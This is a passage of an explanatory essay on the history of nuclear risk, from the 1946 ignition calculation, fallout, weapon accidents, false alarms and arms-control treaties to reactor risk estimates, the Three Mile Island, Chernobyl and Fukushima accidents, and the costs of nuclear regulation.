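Nobody could settle by experiment whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so the physicists had to calculate. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release at each temperature with the energy that the heated air would lose. Fusing nuclei throw out fast particles, which heat the nuclei around them, and those nuclei heat the electrons. The electrons then give off radiation, which escapes instead of heating the next layer because air is transparent to it. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched.

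The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin narrowed as the air grew hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

They still called "further work on the subject highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory repeated the analysis with better physics and ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans. The original conclusion was therefore right, but the physicists who reached it worked for the project whose bombs they were assessing, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking it. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worried about a planned underwater test in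 1946, wrote that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

A month before the first test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, tried to predict how the bomb would affect international politics. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly through secrecy or by buying up uranium, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic facts and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, almost certainly had its own uranium. The scientists thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had expected the Soviets to need up to 20 years.

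Franck and colleagues predicted the weapons less accurately. They thought a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first test did so five weeks after their report. Within nine years the United States had exploded a device about 750 times as powerful.

The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to give up the bomb if other countries agreed to supervision. The report added that anyone who thought agreement impossible had even more reason to wait, because the arms race would start the morning after the first demonstration and the United States could use any delay to build up its lead. A panel of senior Manhattan Project physicists disagreed and concluded, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, that no technical test would convince Japan to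 surrender. A demonstration probably would not have won Stalin's trust either, since his spies had already told him about the bomb.

### The attempt at international control

The American government tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, published a plan by a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal. The advisers argued that a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at the owner's intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only the harmless uses to national governments. A government that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The authority would also spread its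 plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no decisive lead and the others would have time to respond.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

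Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's terms would have stopped the Soviet programme while the Americans still had bombs. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to let foreigners own Soviet mines on any terms, so historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. The Collingridge dilemma does not explain the failure well, because in mid-1946 only one country had bombs, about nine of them, and many people in its government understood the danger. Those who wanted control had no way to make an agreement safe for both sides. A state that gave up the bomb also had nothing to replace it with, whereas CFC makers could sell substitutes once a treaty bound their competitors too.

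### Castle Bravo and fallout

Both countries went on to develop hydrogen bombs, which use a fission explosion to set off fusion. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini on 1 March 1954, a US bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Its planners had expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel, as almost inert, but it produced extra tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. However, the Archive noted in 2014 that the exact reason for the error was still classified.

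*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, concludes that fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the expected yield, because a smaller explosion would have made a cloud of similar height and shape. Popular accounts also blame the unexpected yield for this fallout, but the book reports that the task force based its precautions for people on the maximum yield. Eleven days before the test, the designers had told the test's scientific leaders that the yield might reach about 15 megatons.

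The worse mistake was in predicting where the debris would go. In 1952 the United States had exploded a 10-megaton device called Mike and could account for only about 5% of its radioactive debris. Some planners thought the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. Others doubted it, and the task force kept its rule that high-altitude winds should blow away from inhabited islands. But they all assumed that debris from such a height would take more than 12 hours to fall, and would by then be too thin and too weakly radioactive to matter. So for Bravo they modelled the source of the fallout as a column of debris 15 miles wide, reaching only to the base of the stratosphere.

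They then added safety margins to this model. They allowed for 12 hours of fallout, although experience suggested six. They included smaller particles than earlier planners had, and they widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

Bravo exploded on a coral reef and sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral. The cloud spread about 100 miles across at the bottom of the stratosphere, and coarse radioactive grains fell quickly from it. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. The safety margins did little good because they adjusted the numbers in a model that put the source of the fallout in the wrong place. A headline in a later National Security Archive collection quotes an American weapons designer as saying that they didn't know what they were doing.

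Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The authorities evacuated 236 people from the islands, along with 28 American servicemen, but left the people of Rongelap there for two days. They meant to keep the accident quiet, but a Japanese fishing boat, the Fukuryu Maru or Lucky Dragon, had been working just outside the official danger area. It reached port two weeks after the test with 23 contaminated men aboard, one of whom died that September. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed an unexpected change in the wind, but the task force's scientists knew the forecast had been essentially correct.

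Rongelap's people went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated. The National Cancer Institute estimated that American tests might account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, according to a press report that the National Security Archive reproduces.

Scientists had expected some fallout from the beginning. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, written at Los Alamos, Reines (1947) estimated how many bombs it would take to pollute the air. By 1953 researchers were testing food and human skeletons around the world for strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in growing bones. But harm from small doses looks like ordinary disease, as the harm from leaded petrol did, so nobody can say which cancers fallout caused. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the open-air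 tests in Nevada, mostly in the 1950s, would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans.

### Nuclear winter

Military planners spent decades calculating blast and radiation before anyone seriously examined the smoke from the fires. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests could put enough soot into the air to darken the sky. Richard Turco and four colleagues published the first detailed model in December 1983. They predicted that a large war would lower temperatures on land below freezing for months, even in summer, which became known as nuclear winter. By then the world had tens of thousands of warheads, and governments had planned for war without considering an effect that might starve countries far from the fighting.

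Later models in the 1980s predicted milder cooling, but since 2007 climate scientists using modern models have again predicted severe, long-lasting effects. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Researchers mainly dispute how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a burning city and found that much less soot reached the stratosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Researchers cannot resolve the dispute through observation, because nuclear weapons have burned only two cities, Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

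### Accidents with weapons in service

Engineers could repair the weapons themselves, and most of the repairs followed accidents. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged, as if the crew had dropped it on purpose (Los Angeles Times, *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, 2013). Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, later found that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had no effect in the air and that the aircraft's break-up had defeated two others. Only a low-voltage switch remained.

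Jones thought that an electrical short during the break-up could have bypassed the switch and caused a nuclear explosion. His memo was a critique of a popular account of the accident. Wellerstein's *Final switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) notes that Jones found major errors in that account, including an overstated yield, but still concluded that the bomb had come very close to detonating.

The accident also shows why counting safety devices can mislead. Suppose each of four devices fails independently in one of every 100 accidents. All four would then fail together in one of every 100 million accidents. But if one kind of accident disables three of them at once, the chance that all four fail in such an accident is one in 100. These figures are illustrative, but Jones reached a similar judgement about the real bomb, which he considered unsafe for airborne alert.

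After Goldsboro, the United States continued airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. A B-52 carrying nuclear weapons collided with a tanker over Spain in January 1966, and another crashed in Greenland in January 1968. The Pentagon stopped the flights only after the second crash, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). In both crashes, conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

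The government acted faster to prevent unauthorized use of the weapons. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases saw American bombs on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. These locks prevent a weapon from being armed without the correct code. The armed services resisted similar controls on long-range missiles because a lost code might prevent a launch in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force kept one set of launch codes at all zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this.

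Engineers at Sandia also redesigned the way bombs detonate. In designs from 1977 onwards, a barrier surrounds the parts that set off the explosion. "Strong links" in the barrier pass electricity only after they receive a particular pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. "Weak links" inside the barrier are parts that the bomb needs to explode, and they stop working at temperatures or stresses that the strong links can withstand. A fire therefore disables the bomb before the strong links fail.

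These improvements were slow to reach weapons already in service. In 1974, Sandia's engineers were urging the Air Force to retire or refit older weapons. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with older nuclear missiles burned for hours at a base in North Dakota while the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The Defense Department did not take missiles of that type off bombers on alert until 1990.

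### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software for a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles, and identified the alarm as false. NORAD afterwards built a separate facility for tests.

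In June 1980 the warning system failed in a different way. It regularly sent messages reporting zero incoming missiles to confirm that the lines were working. A faulty chip worth 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos, so screens showed 2, 220 or 2,200 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. Routine checks for corrupted messages were common in commercial computing, but the warning system had none until engineers added one after the failure.

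The best-known Soviet false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm, and engineers changed the system. It is not certain that Petrov prevented a war, because his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. The rest of the world did not learn about the incident until the 1990s.

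The political scientist Scott Sagan searched military archives for similar episodes and published the results in *The Limits of Safety* in 1993. He found that safety measures had sometimes created new ways for nuclear forces to fail. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

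Sagan's most striking example is the radar station at Thule in Greenland, which would have given early warning of a missile attack. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling overhead so that, if headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether an enemy had destroyed it or a line had broken. But the plane carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed on the station and a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the plane, and sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion. The start of a Soviet attack would have looked the same. In 1968, a B-52 flying this mission crashed seven miles from the base.

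Secrecy made such combinations harder to find. Units had reason to hide their mistakes, commanders tended to blame individuals, and classification kept what one organisation knew from others that needed it. Aviation had a system for sharing near misses from 1976, but Jones's 1969 memo on Goldsboro did not reach the public until 2013. Defenders of the nuclear forces can fairly reply that people caught every false alarm and that no accident has set off a nuclear explosion. Sagan attributed part of that record to luck, but the archives do not show how much.

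### Treaties

Castle Bravo led to protests around the world, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a halt, arguing that the Soviet Union could break it and catch up. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, nine years after Bravo and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up tests in the air, under water and in space. France continued testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, but the treaty still sharply reduced global fallout. It did not slow the arms race, because the three countries moved their tests underground.

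While arguing for a test ban in March 1963, Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Kennedy was right that many countries could build the bomb, but most decided not to.

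Kennedy's forecast described what might happen if efforts at control failed. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and almost every country has since joined. The countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it declared, so in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced wider inspection powers that countries could choose to accept. It is hard to say how much the treaty achieved by itself, because American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and bombs are expensive.

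The existing arsenals shrank later still, from about 70,000 warheads worldwide in 1986 to about 12,000 now. This was mainly because the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to some cuts as the Cold War ended and made others unilaterally.

Many of these corrections have since lapsed. The United States withdrew in 2019 from the treaty that banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. China has never accepted a numerical limit and has expanded its arsenal to more than 600 warheads. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United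 States, have not done so. Treaties are less durable than technical fixes such as safer switches, which usually last as long as the bomb, because treaties depend on governments wanting to keep them.

### What can survival show?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some people credit deterrence and the repairs to the system, and others credit luck. A short calculation shows how much the record can help to decide between these explanations.

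The first Soviet test, in August 1949, made a war between two nuclear powers possible, and 77 years have passed since then. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through all 77 without a war is (1 − p)^77. The larger p is, the more surprising the actual record becomes. At the usual 95% level of confidence, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives this test satisfies:

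(1 − p)^77 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 0.038

A constant yearly risk of up to about 3.8% is therefore compatible with the record. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and much smaller risks fit the record better:

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 2% | 21% | 64% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 86% |

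So the same 77 years are consistent with both a 5% and an 86% chance of war by 2076, and narrowing that range requires other evidence.

The risk also varied over time, although the calculation treats it as constant. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, an impression that nobody can check. If 1962 carried a risk of one in three and every other year a risk of 0.5%, the chance of getting through all 77 years would have been 46%, the same as with a steady 1%. But if no crisis like 1962 happened again, the chance of war in the next 50 years would be 22% instead of 39%. Coded locks and better warning systems have presumably reduced some risks since 1962, while the spread of weapons to India, Pakistan and North Korea has created others, so even a perfect measure of the past average might not apply to the future.

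A second weakness is that only survivors can do the counting. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each enter the nuclear age in 1949, and suppose that any nuclear war would kill everyone. At a yearly risk of 3.8%, about 50 worlds would still have people after 77 years. At 0.1%, about 926 would. In either case, every surviving historian would see no nuclear war in their world's past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Some philosophers reply that people are more likely to find themselves alive if the risk is low, so survival is still evidence of safety. The dispute is unresolved.

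This matters most for a war that would leave nobody alive. Most nuclear wars would probably leave some survivors, even under the worst famine estimates, and those people would know that a war had happened. The absence of a smaller nuclear war since 1949 is therefore ordinary evidence about the risk of one.

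## Nuclear power since the 1950s

A power reactor runs on the same chain reaction as a fission bomb, but keeps it slow enough to boil water for a turbine. When a reactor fails, people survive to investigate and can change other reactors. But governments licensed plants before the plants ran, rather than planning to learn reactor safety from disasters, so somebody had to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened.

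### Estimating the risk in advance

In 1954 the US Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, but insurers would cover only a fraction of what a bad accident might cost. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a worst-case study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). In its worst case, a reactor lost its cooling, its emergency cooling and its containment (the sealed building around it), which could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Experts put the chance at about one in a million for each year a reactor ran, but the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Congress then capped the compensation for an accident at $560 million, 8% of the estimated damage.

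Reactors soon grew much larger. A 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, and the AEC did not publish the update. A credible estimate of the probability of such an accident might have made the worst case less alarming, but nobody could supply one. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant, thought that emergency shutdown failed about once in 1,000 attempts, because a single defect can disable every backup at once. Wellock notes that such a defect had already disabled every backup at a West German reactor.

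In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try a more systematic method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, that year. The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

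Here is a small example with invented numbers. A cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the reactor, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. Both need the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. If these failures are independent, the fault tree gives the chance that emergency cooling fails as about:

1/100 × 1/100 + 1/1,000 = 0.0011

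Suppose also that the containment fails in one melt out of ten. The event tree then has three branches:

| After the pipe bursts | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | No melt | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | Melt, little release | About 1 in 1 million |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | Melt, large release | About 1 in 9 million |

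The power supply accounts for ten-elevenths of the risk of a meltdown, so a third pump would barely help, but a second, separate power supply would cut the risk by about 90%. Engineers can use a fault tree to find such weak points even if they distrust its final figure. However, the tree includes only failures that somebody thought of. If a flood that the tree omits knocks out all cooling once in 10,000 years, the true risk of a meltdown is more than 90 times the tree's figure.

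Rasmussen's team examined thousands of accident paths and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, uncertain by a factor of five either way. They expected most melts to kill nobody. Their summary said 100 reactors were no more likely than a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. According to an NRC history, the summary presented these low probabilities with a confidence that hid their uncertainty. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor melted in Pennsylvania.

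### The estimate and the record

Five commercial power reactors have since melted down in major accidents, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, had counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation worldwide by January 2026. That is about one meltdown per 4,100 reactor-years, nearly five times the rate in the study. At the study's rate, the chance of five or more independent meltdowns over that many reactor-years would be about 0.4%.

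But the three Fukushima reactors melted because of one tsunami. If they count as one accident, the world has had three. The chance of three or more at the study's rate is about 9%, so the record is not conclusive evidence that the rate was too low. The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one such meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is consistent with the estimate. Rasmussen's team warned against applying their rate to later reactors, which they expected to be safer.

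The record looks worse when more accidents are counted. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, mentions a partial melt at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 and about ten others, mostly in military or experimental reactors. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-damage events in about 19,000 reactor-years, treating Fukushima as one event.

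The study was right that a core can melt without killing anyone, but it underestimated how much land people might have to leave and how much money an accident could cost. The largest accident in the study would have forced people to leave 290 square miles and done $14 billion of damage, about $80 billion in today's money. Evacuation orders at Fukushima covered more than 400 square miles, and the Japanese government expects compensation and clean-up to cost roughly $100 billion, not including the cost of dismantling the reactors.

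### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve opened to relieve pressure in the second reactor at Three Mile Island and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because a gauge suggested the system was too full, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and people nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray.

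The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake. But the reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that built both reactors, urged it to send its customers new instructions. The company still had not done so 13 months later, when the Pennsylvania reactor melted. Similarly, in 1974, one airline's warning had not reached another airline's pilots.

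Rasmussen's study had also identified small leaks and operator error as serious dangers, while regulators concentrated on bursts in the largest pipes. The accident restored the study's reputation, and the NRC came to use such studies widely. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, and concluded from the accident that some systems are too complex to make safe.

The NRC required better control rooms, new emergency instructions and more realistic training. Utilities also realised that one careless company could ruin all of them, and within nine months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects and grades every American plant and circulates reports of mishaps. It keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn one another's grades and an insurer uses them in setting premiums. After the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators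 had been sleeping on duty, INPO told the owner's board that its managers were to blame, and the top executives left.

American plants became much more reliable, producing about 90% of their maximum output after 2000, compared with less than 60% around 1980. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a liner about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the pressure. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught the damage in time, although inspectors had been visiting the plant for years.

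### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. The operators had let the reactor fall to an unstable low power and had withdrawn most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the chain reaction. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged.

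Two features of the reactor's design caused the surge. In most Western reactors, the reaction slows when cooling water turns to steam, but in this one it sped up. The control rods also had graphite sections that briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. The reactor had no Western-style containment to hold the radioactive material.

Soviet engineers had seen both problems. A reactor of this type near Leningrad suffered a partial melt in 1975, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 revealed the effect of the rods. The designers proposed changes but thought the dangerous conditions were unlikely, and they did not properly explain the danger to the operators. Soviet officials blamed the operators in 1986. IAEA advisers at first largely accepted that account, but in 1992 they put much more of the blame on the design.

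According to the World Nuclear Association, the Chernobyl explosion killed two people and radiation poisoning killed another 28 within three months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, which is usually treatable. Estimates of eventual deaths from all cancers range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe. As with fallout from bomb tests, nobody can check these estimates by counting cases.

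After the accident, Soviet engineers modified the control rods, changed the fuel and made shutdown faster in the remaining reactors of this type. Russia still runs several of them. Swedish workers had detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted anything, and governments later agreed to warn one another of accidents. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams from one country to inspect plants in another. WANO copied INPO's methods but had less leverage because no strong common regulator or insurer backed it.

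### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The reactors shut down and the backup generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami up to 15 metres high flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and three cores melted without cooling. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and supplied enough power to save two other reactors.

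The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant expected waves of about 3 metres, and its owner, TEPCO, later raised the figure to nearly 6. In 2002 government seismologists warned that a great tsunami could start anywhere along the trench offshore. TEPCO's engineers used that warning in 2008 to calculate waves of up to 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research and did not build new defences. The company gave its regulator the 15.7-metre estimate four days before the disaster in March 2011. In 1999 a flood had disabled safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France. French operators then strengthened their defences, but TEPCO did not, even though operators shared lessons through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

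A parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made and said that the regulators had served the industry. But criminal courts acquitted TEPCO's former executives, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. The judges did not think the tsunami forecast was reliable enough to oblige the company to shut the plant. However, TEPCO could have waterproofed rooms or moved generators uphill for far less than closing the plant would have cost, and it did not need to be certain of the forecast to do so.

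Japan set up a new regulator in 2012 and shut all its reactors until they could meet tougher rules. American plant operators bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where one disaster was unlikely to destroy them all. The World Association of Nuclear Operators began inspecting plants more often.

### Frequent and extreme accidents

It is hard to tell whether all these repairs have reduced the risk, because major accidents are rare. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, therefore compiled a list of 174 nuclear accidents, including small ones, and estimated the cost of each in dollars. They counted lost output, clean-up and evacuation, and added $6 million for each death.

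The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million began to fall in the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. It then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. The median cost of an accident also fell after Three Mile Island, from $283 million to $77 million.

The largest accidents did not become correspondingly rarer. Wheatley and colleagues fitted a model to accidents since 1980 in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is proportional to x^−0.55. An accident is therefore only about 3.5 times less likely to exceed a cost ten times as high. Under this pattern, a few events cause most of the damage, and Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total. Better training and equipment may have prevented many ordinary failures but done little to prevent extreme ones. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another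 accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but stressed the "tremendous estimation uncertainty" in such figures.

Part of this change could have a less worrying explanation. Operators reported more small accidents after 1979, which would lower the median even if nothing else changed. The cost figures are also doubtful. The paper's estimate for Chernobyl is about $30 billion, but Belarus has estimated its own losses over 30 years at $235 billion. A larger figure for Chernobyl would reduce Fukushima's share of the total but increase the combined share of the extreme accidents. The fall in ordinary accidents is much better established than any forecast of the next disaster.

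### The cost of caution

Even without disasters, coal plants kill many more people than reactors do, because their smoke causes heart and lung disease. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03. Its nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from Fukushima. If Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, which is near the top of the published estimates, the nuclear figure rises to about 0.64, still less than a thirtieth of coal's. The coal figure comes from a 2007 European study, so it will be too high for the cleanest modern plants and too low for the dirtiest.

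In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists then at NASA and Columbia University, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, and had caused about 4,900. They assumed that coal would otherwise have supplied 95% of the electricity that reactors generated and gas the rest, then multiplied each amount by the fuel's death rate. Sovacool and other critics objected that countries could have saved energy or built renewables instead. That is a reasonable criticism of the 95% assumption, particularly for later years, but the estimate would still be about 460,000 deaths prevented if fossil fuels had replaced only a quarter of the electricity.

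Reactions to Fukushima did similar harm. Officials in Fukushima prefecture link roughly 2,300 deaths to the disaster's aftermath. Nearly all came from the evacuation and its hardships, especially among elderly people. The Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from cancer to radiation. Japan also replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 more deaths by 2014 because people heated their homes less. Germany decided to close its reactors early, and Stephen Jarvis and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the extra fossil fuel burned there was causing about 1,100 deaths a year. Both estimates come from statistical models because, as with delays to good drugs, nobody can identify the victims.

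Safety rules can also make reactors too expensive to build. In the United States, inflation-adjusted construction costs per unit of capacity more than doubled during the 1970s. The economist Charles Komanoff argued in 1981 that regulators kept tightening the rules because the number of reactors was growing, and each one had to become safer to keep the total risk from rising. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to meet a new rule while paying interest on their loans. But utilities had cancelled many orders before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

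In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses such as engineering services and supervision of workers, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation still added to the cost of supervision, since some of the extra supervisors were there to document compliance. South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly with experienced teams, brought its costs down.

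The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). They were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders had started work before finishing the detailed design, and suppliers delivered faulty modules. But the NRC had also required changes to the outer building so that it could withstand an aircraft crash. Both sides in the dispute can therefore cite Vogtle, though poor management seems to have caused more of the delay and extra cost.

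### Licensing reforms since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump sided with the critics of regulation and ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very low doses, which justifies spending money to reduce even tiny exposures. Effects at such doses are very hard to measure, but a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers found an increase in cancer at low doses, which gives regulators some reason to keep the assumption. In Britain, a government taskforce recommended in November 2025 that a single commission take the main decisions on nuclear projects, so that several regulators don't duplicate work.

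Opponents fear that the American reforms will make the regulator promote nuclear power again. *Overview of the White House plan* (Gunter, 2026), testimony to Vermont legislators for the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, describes the changes as serving a nuclear revival. Congress split up the AEC in 1974 partly because the public did not trust one agency to both promote reactors and judge their safety. Supporters reply that a regulator that considers only the danger from reactors will ignore deaths from the coal and gas plants that run in their place.

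## Theories of accidents and of trial and error

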